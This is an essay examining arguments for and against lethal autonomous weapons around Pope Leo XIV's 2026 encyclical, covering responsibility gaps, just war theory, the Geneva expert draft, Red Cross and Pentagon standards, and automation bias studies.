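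An obvious objection is that this reasoning would also apply to smart bombs and any other weapon that keeps its users safe. Heyns answered that a war in which one side faces no physical risk differs in kind from one in which it faces less. That isn't fully convincing, since a pilot who drops bombs from a great height on an enemy without air defences also faces very little danger. Leo's argument has the same problem, because in n. 198 he says that *any* technology for attacking people without seeing their faces lowers the moral threshold of conflict. That description fits artillery better than a piloted drone, whose operator may watch someone for days before firing.

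Still, the prediction is reasonable. Simpson and Müller, who defend the robots, call this "threshold objection" serious and don't claim to have answered it. Owuamanam adds that the extra violence would be uneven, because only the side with the machines would stop feeling the harm of war. He writes that the Maxim gun, an early machine gun, produced massacres rather than cleaner battles when colonial forces used it against men with spears and shields in the First Matabele War of 1893.

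However, the prediction gets weaker as machines improve. If the machine in the example made mistakes in 0.5% of strikes, the government could carry out 2,000 strikes before wrongful deaths reached 10. Heyns gave reasons to expect more strikes, but did not estimate whether the number would double or increase tenfold.

The example also shows the difference between an absolute prohibition and a prediction about consequences. If the number of strikes stays at 200, someone who opposes these weapons only because they will multiply strikes should drop the objection, but someone who thinks a machine must never decide to kill must still object and accept that 6 people may die as a result. Leo uses both kinds of argument, but his "never" commits him to the absolute prohibition.

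The rule might lead to fewer than 6 extra deaths. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the American philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) argued that if a machine can tell civilians from fighters better than a person can, it should advise the person instead of replacing them. If crews with such an adviser made mistakes in 3% (also an invented figure) of the 200 strikes, they would wrongly kill 6 people, and the rule would lead to 2 extra deaths instead of 6. But advice helps only if people take it. On the Vincennes, the ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

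Owuamanam refuses to weigh the numbers. He writes that talk of "acceptable risk" can obscure what people are deciding, and he wants killing by machine to become as unthinkable as using poison. States banned poison, he says, because nobody who uses it can predict or contain whom it kills. But a machine that killed only the people its owners intended would not resemble poison in that respect, so the comparison raises the question he wanted to avoid. The International Committee of the Red Cross took a narrower position in October 2025. Owuamanam reports that it wants to prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or pose an unacceptable risk of breaking the law, and to strictly regulate the rest.

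### Speed and second thoughts

Both critics and supporters of autonomous weapons think war is becoming too fast for humans. In *Killer Robots*, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007) predicted that pilots would often have too little time to make a decision. He thought that once one country had weapons that could operate without human oversight, every other country would have a strong reason to get them. Arkin also thinks battles are becoming too fast for soldiers to make sound decisions, but he sees this as a reason to favour machines.

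Leo draws the opposite conclusion. People responsible for an act that can't be undone need time to find out whether they are wrong, and a weapon whose advantage is speed takes that time away.

But a frightened soldier who shoots at once also does something irreversible. Heyns noted that a robot could move closer to an unknown person and fire only if that person fired first. That would give a civilian more time than a soldier might. Leo's argument is therefore an argument against fast weapons, autonomous or not. It applies to autonomous weapons when competition with an enemy pushes their owners to let them act before anyone could intervene, as Sparrow expected. It is much weaker against systems that shoot down incoming missiles, where speed is essential and the target is not a person.

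### Who answers for the death?

Sparrow is better known for his argument about responsibility. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face the charge when there is no pilot.

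The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong people. If the system also learns from experience, the programmers could not predict or control what it did. The commander who sent it out never ordered the attack, and the more the machine really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choice.

In Sparrow's view, the machine can't be held responsible either, because punishment has to make the offender suffer and he doesn't think a machine can. If engineers built one whose suffering moved us as a person's does, it could be held responsible, but it would also matter morally as much as the soldier it replaced, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone.

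Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes a wrongful death and no person can fairly be blamed. Sparrow thinks that a just war requires someone to answer for every death, so he concludes that using autonomous weapons would be wrong. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control and too young to answer for what they do.

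Simpson and Müller use this comparison to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight, and nobody doubts that Kony is responsible for the people those children killed. Adults who arm someone unfit to use a weapon are at least negligent. In the same way, a commander who launches a machine without knowing what it will do is still responsible for the result, because the commander decided to launch it.

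This is a good answer when the commander is reckless, but it is harder to apply when everyone has been careful and a well-tested machine kills a child anyway. Simpson and Müller accept that there may then be nobody to blame. They compare this to a bridge that collapses after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years. If the engineers met a reasonable standard, the deaths are tragic but nobody's fault. Simpson and Müller argue that governments should set a similar standard for weapons, called a "tolerance level", and test the weapons before licensing them.

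A bereaved family might not accept the comparison, since bridges aren't built to kill people. Sparrow says that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. An official who tells them that the weapon performed within its tolerance level hasn't answered either question.

Other writers have tried to fill the responsibility gap. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would at least address Sparrow's worry about treating officers unfairly, because the person would have volunteered. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends punishing the machine itself. More practically, Heyns proposed that states could assign responsibility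 before they use a weapon, fit it with recording devices, and review the footage every time it kills someone.

Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than Leo's rule does. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery shells. They might hit the wrong place, but the officer who ordered their use was plainly responsible. He saw a gap in responsibility only with machines that form and revise their own aims. A simple drone that attacks anything shaped like a tank doesn't do that, but it meets the diplomats' definition of an autonomous weapon and may kill the people inside the tank.

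Leo's version is different and, I think, easier to defend. In his peace message of December 2025, he complained that leaders *shirk* responsibility, which implies that they still have it. If Francis was right that only people decide, then a person has always made a decision, at the latest when switching the weapon on. The danger is that this person can now convincingly blame the machine.

Simpson and Müller's reply doesn't affect this version, because people who deserve blame often escape it. Greater accuracy wouldn't affect it either, since someone should still be held accountable for a wrongful death, however rare. But Heyns's measures might do much to solve the problem, so Leo's worry about responsibility supports strict accountability rules at least as well as it supports a ban.

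### What do we owe an enemy?

Arguments about accuracy mostly concern civilians. Heyns also asked whether it is wrong for a machine to kill *anyone*, including an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully shoot. If it is, he wrote, no level of technical competence could justify it. He thought a human has to make the decision and bear the weight of each life lost, and that machines, which "lack morality and mortality", should not have power over life and death. Sparrow had made a similar point about respect, writing that we treat our enemies like vermin if nobody takes responsibility for killing them.

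Asaro gives the most detailed defence of this position, using an analogy with courts. A defendant has a right to a correct verdict, but also to a process in which people hear the arguments, consider whether the rules fit the case, and can be challenged afterwards. A machine that made fewer mistakes than judges would still deny the defendant that process. Asaro thinks human judgement is part of justice itself, so a machine would not be an acceptable replacement however well it performed. Killing someone in war also overrides a basic human right, so he concludes that every such killing requires an informed human decision.

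If dignity requires someone to consider each person before killing them, artillery violates it too. A gunner may lawfully shell a barracks full of sleeping soldiers without knowing anything about any of them.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that the supposed contrast between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is illusory because both convey the same attitude to the enemy. Simpson and Müller add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention. They expect the horror of being killed by a robot to fade as robots become familiar, much as shoppers got used to self-checkout machines.

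The comparison with artillery is much stronger than the one with shopping, which is weak because people can get used to things that are wrong. A defender of the dignity argument could accept the artillery comparison and say that much of modern warfare is also an affront to human dignity, but then the argument isn't specifically about machines. Leo might well agree with that view of warfare, since he writes in n. 198 that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable.

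The comparison with artillery doesn't answer one of Heyns's points, which is that soldiers can be better than the law requires as well as worse, and sometimes spare an enemy they are allowed to kill. A machine built to meet the legal minimum wouldn't do that. In the invented example, a pilot might have called off a few of the crews' 190 strikes out of pity, but an error rate wouldn't count those strikes because they were lawful. An engineer could reply that a machine can follow gentler rules than the law demands, or disable people instead of killing them, as Heyns recognised. Whether following such a rule would count as mercy depends on what one thinks the machine lacks.

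### Conscience and calculation

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer the closest secular equivalent of Leo's claim that moral judgement isn't calculation. They think many of the usual arguments against autonomous weapons are weak, but they defend two.

One argument is that nobody can codify morality. However long a list of moral rules is, someone still has to judge whether a rule fits the case and what to do when two rules conflict. A machine that works by following rules would therefore lack the judgment that moral decisions require.

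Asaro discusses an example of this from the law of war. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. The Red Cross has set three tests for direct participation: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be intended to support one side against the other. Someone carrying a rifle through a village might meet all three or be protecting their family from looters. Asaro notes that the Red Cross calls these tests guidance, because applying them takes an understanding of people's motives and circumstances.

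This objection was stronger in 2015 than it is now. Developers no longer write out rules for most advanced AI systems, but train them on huge numbers of examples. The systems pick up patterns that nobody has codified, and people learn much of their moral judgement from examples too. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known computer system could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives, which few people would say so confidently today. Defending Leo's claim in this form would require showing that learning from examples can never amount to judgement, which doesn't follow from the fact that morality can't be codified.

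Purves and his co-authors' other, more durable argument is that a machine wouldn't act for the right reasons even if it always did what a good soldier would do. They give the examples of a soldier who obeys the laws of war but fights out of racial hatred, and a sociopath whom moral reasons don't move. Most people would object to an army that recruited such soldiers as a matter of policy, even if none of them ever killed the wrong person. A machine resembles the sociopath, since nothing about the person it targets matters to it.

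This comes close to what Leo means by recognising the other as a person, and it doesn't depend on how often the machine makes mistakes. But Purves and colleagues see a strong moral reason against letting machines kill, not an absolute ban. That reason could be outweighed if machines turned out to be much better than soldiers at avoiding wrongful deaths. If the sociopath in their example would kill 4 innocent people where an ordinary soldier would kill 10, it is not obvious that a decent commander should send the ordinary soldier.

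*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects both their arguments and Sparrow's, and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Saying that a machine decides to kill is in tension with saying that it cannot make real decisions. If it cannot, then the people who built and launched it made the decision, and one should ask about their reasons. Francis's distinction between choosing and deciding avoids the contradiction but leads to the same question. A commander who sends out a machine to protect civilians may be acting for excellent reasons.

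Owuamanam replies that although the commander authorises the weapon, at the moment of death nobody "holds that death in conscience and chooses it". The commander may have had good reasons to launch the machine without having had a reason to kill this particular person. That is true, but it is also true of the gunner who fires on the barracks.

In n. 198 Leo concedes that giving AI systems sound values is still worthwhile. This fits his rule, because software that only recommends targets will do less harm if its makers have trained it to be cautious about civilians, and the person who gives the order still needs a conscience. But the concession also helps the case of Arkin, who wanted to build machines that behave better than frightened or vengeful soldiers. If sound values make a machine safer, it is fair to ask why the safest machine should not be allowed to act on them. Leo has to answer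 that a conscience is more than a set of good values reliably applied. Catholics already believe this. A secular reader could agree with him because of the sociopath example, but would probably find it harder to say "never" if letting machines decide would save many more lives.

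## Does the rule still depend on just war theory?

Leo's rule that no machine may decide to kill rests mainly on grounds other than just war theory, which he calls "outdated" six paragraphs before he states the rule. Catholics have judged wars by the theory since Augustine developed it in the fifth century, and Leo himself uses parts of it against autonomous weapons. Critics say he has rejected a standard he needs, and they are right that he needs it to judge wars and to tell a human commander which attacks are permissible.

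Just war theory sets conditions for going to war. A government needs a just cause, normally defence against an attack. War must be the last resort and proportionate, meaning it must not do more harm than it prevents. Most versions also require a legitimate authority, a right intention and a reasonable chance of success.

More limits apply once fighting starts. Under the principle of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants. Proportionality now applies to each attack, so the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military gain. These limits bind both sides, so even an army defending its own country can fight unjustly.

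The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, presents its conditions for going to war as conditions for "legitimate defense". National Catholic Register's *Can Wars Still Be Just?* lists them: the aggressor's damage must be "lasting, grave, and certain", every other means of ending the conflict must have failed, the defenders must have serious prospects of success, and their use of arms must not cause worse evils than it removes. The Catechism (n. 2309) calls these the traditional elements of "just war" doctrine, so it is hard to see how anyone could keep legitimate defence while abandoning the doctrine.

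### An outdated theory still in use

Leo appears to attempt this in n. 192. He writes that just war theory "is now outdated", because people have too often used it "to justify any kind of war", but he keeps a right to self-defence "in the strictest sense". He says he is reaffirming this, presumably because Francis wrote in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli Tutti* that it was very difficult nowadays to invoke the old criteria.

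The sentence came out during an argument about the war in Iran. The United States and Israel had attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and in April the American vice-president, JD Vance, cited more than a thousand years of just war theory against the Pope's criticism. An Italian journalist asked Leo about this on the flight to Madrid on 6 June. "There is no just war there", he answered, according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo makes clear Iran is not a 'just war'* (2026). In the Vatican News report, *Pope Leo XIV renews call for peace during flight to Spain* (Perez, 2026), he says that in Iran "the criteria for a just war are not present". Leo thus applied the theory's criteria to the war, but in the same answer he called the theory dated, saying it came from centuries when nobody could imagine today's weapons.

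Leo has given two reasons for calling just war theory outdated, abuse by governments and the destructive power of modern weapons, and neither shows that any of its criteria is wrong. The Catechism already says that the power of modern weapons "weighs very heavily" in judging whether a war would do more harm than good. Fewer wars pass that test when weapons are more destructive, but the test stays the same. The argument about destructive power also fits nuclear weapons much better than autonomous ones, since a small attack drone carries less explosive than an artillery shell.

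Leo then uses just war theory in his own case against autonomous weapons. In n. 197 he objects, as *Antiqua et Nova* did, that they undermine the principle of last resort. In n. 199 he invokes the principle of distinction, insisting that those who select targets must not confuse combatants with non-combatants. In n. 203 he mentions proportionality in responding to aggression.

### The critics' case

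*‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Just War Theory* (2026), from the American Catholic media organisation Word on Fire, asks what would replace the theory. Leo writes that no algorithm can make war morally acceptable, and the article asks what then makes a war unacceptable. It considers utilitarianism, which it describes as approving whatever achieves one's goals most efficiently, and realism, which denies that ethics applies to war. No pope would want either. Dialogue and forgiveness are good aims, but they don't settle what a government may do after an invasion.

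The article also objects that Leo's language can treat both sides of a war alike. On Palm Sunday he said that Jesus rejects the prayers of "those who wage war". In its ordinary sense, that phrase includes Ukrainians, and Word on Fire contrasts their conduct with Russia's deliberate attacks on civilians and its abduction of more than twenty thousand children. It uses the scholar Daniel J. Mahoney's phrase "functional pacifism" for a teaching that permits self-defence in principle but would discourage it in practice.

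Robert Maginnis, a retired American infantry officer, defends just war theory in *Pope Leo Is Wrong about Just War* (The Washington Stand, 2026). He argues that every criterion was meant to make war harder to justify, and that the remedy for abuse is to apply the criteria more strictly. He points out that nobody abolishes contract law because people break contracts. He thinks the arguments over Iran prove that the theory works, since Christians used it to ask whether diplomacy had really failed and whether the president had the authority to attack. Without it, he says, they would have no vocabulary for holding a government to account.

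Maginnis then goes through the dangers Leo sees in military AI and matches each to a just war criterion. If AI makes wars easier to start, last resort matters more. If targeting software can't reliably recognise civilians, distinction becomes more urgent. If machines can escalate a fight before anyone intervenes, proportionality becomes more urgent too. These matches are good, but he is less convincing when he says that blurred accountability calls for a stricter test of legitimate authority. That criterion is about who may start a war, and a legitimate government can still use a weapon when nobody is accountable for its mistakes.

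He also overstates his case on Ukraine. He calls the just war criteria the "only internationally legible moral framework" for distinguishing Ukraine's defence from Russia's invasion. But in March 2022, 141 states at the UN General Assembly deplored the invasion, citing the UN Charter, which forbids states to attack one another and preserves their right to defend themselves. Many of those governments have no connection with Augustine's tradition. Still, the Charter's rule looks a lot like just cause, and a Catholic who supports it needs a moral reason. The critics are right that this reason has usually come from the theory Leo calls outdated.

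### What the defenders say he meant

Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, thinks the dispute is mostly about the word "war". He told Katolsk.no (2026), the website of the Catholic Church in Norway, that after he gave a talk calling Ukraine's resistance a just defensive war, a Catholic archbishop told him just war was a thing of the past. When Reichberg protested, the archbishop replied, "That's not war, that's defense."

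On this reading, Leo rejects "war of choice", the nineteenth-century idea that a state may go to war to settle a dispute or restore its rights. Pius XII said much the same in his 1944 Christmas message, when he called it out of date to think of war as a suitable way to solve international conflicts. Reichberg points out that Leo can't have meant to discard last resort or distinction, because he uses both. In a passage quoted in Catholic Moral Theology's *Is the Ethic Behind Just War Outdated?*, the philosopher Edward Feser agrees that the outdated part is any use of the principles to permit force beyond strict defence.

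Anna Rowlands, a British theologian who helped to present the encyclical at the Vatican, reads it as adding to just war theory. In Catholic News Service's *Encyclical* (2026), she said that the Church has not refused the tradition but doesn't want people to rely on it alone, and that it needs "almost just war theory plus". The additions include a clear chain of responsibility for automated weapons and enough time for moral judgement. These would be useful, but they can't replace the older conditions because they govern how an army uses its weapons, not whether a government should resist an invasion.

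Tobias Winright, a moral theologian and former police officer, defends Leo against the charge of pacifism but concedes much to his critics. In *Did Pope Leo actually reject just war theory?* (2026), published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, he says that Leo opposes war in principle but accepts limited force to protect people. He also quotes the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who observed that the Ten Commandments remain binding even though people break them. Winright concludes that the Church should teach the just war criteria more rigorously, which is nearly what Maginnis says.

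Leo's later remarks support the defenders on pacifism. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo defends military service as a ‘noble mission’* reports that in August he told visiting Portuguese soldiers they had the "noble mission" of defending their country's sovereignty and the rule of law, which a functional pacifist wouldn't say. The word "outdated" is harder for the defenders to explain, since a pope who only wanted to exclude wars of choice could have written that. Daily Sabah's *Pope Leo declares ‘just war’ theory outdated in Vatican document* quotes Marie Dennis, a former leader of the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi, who took him to mean much more and welcomed the encyclical for exposing the "fiction" of a just war.

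The cardinals who met in Rome on 26 and 27 June did not settle the matter. Kurian (2026), in *From aggression to response to aggression*, reported that some suggested speaking of "a right to a proportionate defense" instead. Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington went further, saying that "basically no war is just" but that military force is sometimes morally legitimate. He also complained that governments had made the theory elastic (Catholic News Service, *Cardinals describe candid discussions on war, synodality at Pope Leo's consistory*).

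Renaming just war theory won't stop governments from stretching it. Cardinal Víctor Fernández, who heads the Vatican's doctrine office, told the same meeting that legitimate defence has become a pretext for hugely disproportionate military action. Vladimir Putin cited the UN Charter's article on self-defence when he announced the invasion of Ukraine. If abuse makes a standard outdated, "proportionate defence" will also be outdated soon after the Church adopts it. Leo asked for more theological work on self-defence, and in November *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?* (Mathis, 2026) described a Church still looking for a "successor theory".

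### What the rule needs from the theory

Leo's arguments from conscience, responsibility and the need for time to reconsider use none of the just war criteria. They apply to a defender as much as to an invader.

Maginnis thinks just war theory is indispensable, but he doesn't derive the rule from its criteria. He writes that human beings bear the image of God, that a machine doesn't, and that no algorithm faces a court martial. He regards the image of God as the foundation of just war reasoning, but someone could accept that foundation and the rule while rejecting all of the theory's criteria for going to war.

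Leo's remaining argument is that weapons make violence easier to begin when their users don't have to see the enemy. This argument does need just war theory, or something like it, because making force easier to use is bad only if people would then use it when they shouldn't. Reichberg gives the example of Rwanda in 1994, where outside governments let the genocide happen because, he says, none would risk its own soldiers. In that case the threshold for using force was too high, and he asks what would have happened if someone had sent autonomous weapons.

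His example shows that a lower threshold for using force can be good, but it is a weak argument for the weapons. Militiamen and neighbours did much of the killing with machetes, at roadblocks and in churches, where they were mixed in with their victims. Few settings would make it harder for a machine to tell attackers from victims. Whether a lower threshold is good in a given case depends on when force is justified, which is the question just war theory is meant to answer.

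The rule also doesn't specify how the human should decide. An officer who approves every strike without asking whether the targets are civilians follows the rule and may still be a war criminal. Leo needs the principles of distinction and proportionality to say what that officer should be deciding, and he introduces them a paragraph later. He could take both from the Geneva Conventions and their protocols without the rest of just war theory, but they would then look more like legal conventions than moral requirements.

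### Soldiers defending a river

Suppose a country has done nothing to provoke an invasion, and its soldiers are holding a river crossing after every attempt at negotiation has failed. The invaders are jamming radio signals, so the defenders can't steer drones from a distance. If they hold the crossing with rifles and mortars, about 30 of them will die. If they release autonomous drones that find and attack the soldiers crossing the river, about 5 will die. The civilians have all left, the drones reliably recognise surrender, and the same number of invaders will die either way. (The figures are invented.)

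Just war theory permits the drones because the cause is just, force is the last resort, no civilian is in danger and the harm is proportionate. Leo's rule forbids them if they make the decision to kill, and 25 defenders die as a result. The right to self-defence in n. 192 doesn't create an exception, because it is a right to use force, not to use every weapon, and n. 198 makes no allowance for defenders. So the rule doesn't depend on just war theory, since it prohibits something that meets all of the theory's conditions.

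The rule is also hardest to defend in this case. The defenders didn't start the war, so the worry that drones make wars easier to start hardly applies to them. A named officer released the drones over a known stretch of river and can answer for the result. The drones may act too fast for second thoughts, but the riflemen they replace may too. Only the argument from conscience remains as strong as before, and a reader who was already unsure about it will probably not give up 25 lives for it.

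A Catholic could reply that absolute limits are normal even in a just defence. Soldiers may not kill their prisoners, however dangerous it is to guard them, and Reichberg notes that the Church rules out biological and nuclear weapons in all circumstances. But those limits mostly protect people who aren't fighting. Leo's rule would protect armed invaders, and only from one way of being killed, since human defenders may still shoot them.

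A better reply is that the invaders could have such drones too. If a ban kept both armies from using them, the defenders might lose fewer people than if both sides used them. That depends on the invaders obeying the ban, and a government that has already broken the UN Charter may not. The reply also rests on consequences, so it supports a treaty better than it supports a defender's duty to follow the rule even when the invaders don't.

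Reichberg suggests a way to reduce the conflict. He supports Leo's demand for human control over lethal force, but doesn't think control requires continuous human intervention. The officer at the river knows where the drones will fly and for how long, and that only enemy soldiers are there. If choosing to release the drones under those conditions counts as a human decision to kill, the defenders can use them and still follow Leo's rule.

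## What counts as a human making the decision?

In the river example, the officer chose where and when to release the drones, but not which soldiers they would kill. Whether the officer decided to kill those soldiers depends on how strictly one reads Leo. On a strict reading, a person must choose each target, while on a lenient one, a machine may choose as long as a person supervises it and can stop it. Leo's texts favour the strict reading, but most official standards are closer to the lenient one, and some require even less. An officer who approves targets that software has proposed seems to satisfy both readings, but experiments and reports from recent wars show how easily that approval becomes a formality.

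### What Leo asks for

In n. 198 Leo forbids people to entrust any lethal decision to artificial systems. In n. 200 he describes what should happen instead, which the USCCB sums up as three requirements. A person must always be accountable, through a clear chain of responsibility. Lethal force must stay under human control, and nobody may delegate it to automated processes. Countries must build a shared framework that curbs the arms race and protects civilians and infrastructure.

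The English text of n. 200, as Human Rights Watch quoted it, calls for control that is "effective, self-aware and responsible". In October "self-aware" became "informed", and Leo XIV's Italian also has *informato*. The change may not mean much, but the two words point to different failures. An officer would be informed but hardly self-aware if they knew exactly why the software put a man on a list, but had approved so many names that day that a click no longer felt like killing anyone.

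Like the word "oversight", the phrase "remain subject to" (*soggette a* in the Italian) leaves room for the lenient reading of the October text. Decisions must remain subject to oversight, but they can be even if the overseer doesn't make them. The encyclical doesn't leave room for that reading, because Leo forbids delegating the decision in the same sentence in which he asks for control.

His October example of the "target list" also supports the strict reading, at least in the English text, which Catholic Culture and The Next Web's *Pope Leo urges a ban on lethal autonomous weapons before Geneva talks* (2026) both followed. Armies normally have an officer approve such a list, so it would be an odd example if Leo thought a signature was enough.

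But even the strict reading leaves open how much one decision can cover. A soldier with a rifle decides about one person, while an artillery officer who shells a barracks decides about everyone inside, and the decision is still seen as the officer's. If one order can cover a whole barracks, perhaps it can also cover everyone who crosses a river in the next hour.

But the artillery officer has picked a building that is already there, while the river officer has picked a description and left the machine to find who fits it. Leo doesn't draw this distinction himself, but it makes sense of his rule, and the government experts in Geneva have written something like it into their draft.

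### The Geneva draft

The CCW's expert group has provisionally agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, though no part of its text is final until the whole is agreed. *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 18 December 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The experts added that a system still counts as autonomous even if a person sets the target's parameters. The river drones are therefore autonomous weapons, however carefully the officer described the soldiers they should attack. The description also covers autonomous systems used only to destroy objects.

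Human Rights Watch welcomed both additions in a statement to the group, but worried that the word "identify" could narrow the definition. A government might argue, for example, that its drone isn't autonomous because a separate radar had already identified the targets.

Being autonomous doesn't make a weapon illegal under the draft. States would have to give up autonomous weapons that can't be used lawfully, and they couldn't use one if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Human Rights Watch considers these prohibitions largely a restatement of existing law. For other autonomous weapons, the draft requires "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists ways to ensure it:

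- A human assesses the legal obligations, within a responsible chain of command.
- Commanders limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- The system can't significantly change its own mission without a person, including by learning as it goes.
- Someone can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.

The "and/or" in the last item makes the draft looser than the lenient reading of Leo. A weapon that nobody can call back would satisfy that item if it shut itself down after an hour. Because the invaders are jamming the radio, the river officer couldn't supervise or stop the drones. The officer would therefore fail even the lenient reading, but could satisfy the draft's last item by putting a timer on the drones.

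The experts also want states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to "military objects". Taken literally, that would rule out targeting the soldiers at the river, but it is only something states *should* do. Human Rights Watch still asked for an explicit prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, so it evidently doesn't think the draft contains one. The group also wants to prohibit any system that inherently lacks meaningful human control.

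Another of its objections bears on Leo's word "opaque". The experts deleted a line from an earlier draft that called on states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. Under the current text, a commander must be able to anticipate what a weapon will do, but it isn't clear that the commander must also be able to find out why it attacked one vehicle and not another. The draft does call for understandable interfaces and for measures against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, but neither would necessarily give the commander an explanation.

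### The Red Cross and the Pentagon

The Red Cross cares about who or what the target is as well as how much control a person has. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, it pointed out that the user of such a weapon doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target. It recommended prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and any that are designed or used to attack people. It would allow others to attack military objects, within limits on time, area and scale, if a person could supervise them and step in.

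That proposal would forbid the river drones even if the radio worked perfectly. The Red Cross position is close to the strict reading of Leo when the target is a person and to the lenient reading when it is an object. The heads of the Red Cross and the UN used stronger language about human targets in their joint statement of August 2026. Silverman quotes them as calling "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a moral red line that the world was dangerously close to crossing.

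The American standard is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the directive defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It permits them if people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

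Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. In Geneva in 2018, American diplomats interpreted it as requiring broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it. The river officer made all of those decisions, so the United States could accept the drones even if no one chose any of the targets.

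The Pentagon relies more on procedure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a system must break off an attack or ask a person before continuing if it can't complete the attack as its operators intended. If a system changes how it operates, for example through machine learning, engineers must test it again. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces deploy them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for "urgent military need" (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

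Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the waiver a significant loophole. It also cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the senior review. Congress has since required the Secretary of Defense to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, giving the reasons for it and how long it will last, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

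The directive may soon change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That article appeared on 24 July, so the deadline passed before Leo spoke, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a revised version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Democrats in Congress fear the administration wants to weaken safety protocols and human input.

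The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to specify what human judgement requires. The defence bill it finished drafting on 10 June would require that an operator be able to supervise the system, intervene and take manual control. The system would also have to give its controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. Liang reports that the committee would also forbid using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

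If Congress passes this text, American law would move from something like the 2018 interpretation to something like the lenient reading of Leo. Its prohibition would be as absolute as his only for nuclear weapons. The records of targeting logic might resolve his worry about opaque systems, but records made for investigators help the officer who has to decide only if the officer can read them first.

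### Four weapons

The difference between the two readings is easiest to see in particular weapons.

| Weapon | A person must choose each target | A person must supervise and be able to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | Allowed against missiles, but not against aircraft with people in them | Allowed if the crew has time to intervene |
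| Loitering munition that picks its own target | Forbidden if people may die | Allowed while an operator can watch it and call it off |
| Targeting support system whose list an officer approves | Allowed if the officer really chooses | Allowed if the officer can really refuse |

A strike by a piloted drone clearly counts as a human decision, but human control doesn't guarantee a good one. On 29 August 2021, Americans watched a white Toyota in Kabul for about eight hours, mistook its driver for an Islamic State bomber and killed ten civilians, including the driver and seven children. People chose the target and had effective control, in that they could have called off the strike, but they were badly misinformed.

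A ship's last defence against missiles is often a gun such as the American Phalanx, which can search for, track and shoot at incoming targets automatically. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers its last 6 kilometres in 20 seconds, so a crew that had to approve every shot might fire too late. Destroying a missile kills nobody, so Leo has no obvious reason to object. The Geneva experts would count the gun as an autonomous weapon but allow it. The Pentagon's directive exempts systems of this kind from the senior review when they defend crewed ships and bases. They could still kill people, though, because a computer can mistake an aircraft for a missile.

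Loitering munitions are drones that circle until they find something to attack. Israel's Harpy, on sale since the 1990s, waits for an enemy radar to transmit and then dives into it. Whoever launches it chooses an area and a kind of target, but may not know which radar it will hit or whether anyone is working there. On the strict reading, that person hasn't chosen the target. On the lenient reading, an operator who can see what the drone is about to hit and call it off is supervising it, so the drone could be permissible. If an enemy jams the radio link, that supervision ends and the same drone could become forbidden.

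Targeting support systems aren't autonomous weapons under any of these standards, because a person has to approve the strike. They are the hardest to judge, since a person can formally make every decision while a machine in effect decides.

### When people trust the machine

Psychologists have studied automation bias since the 1990s. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students watch a set of gauges during a simulated flying task. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told the students that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

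When the aid failed to mention a problem, the students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. When the aid recommended something that the gauges showed to be wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, even though they could see the gauges and knew the gauges were more reliable than the aid.

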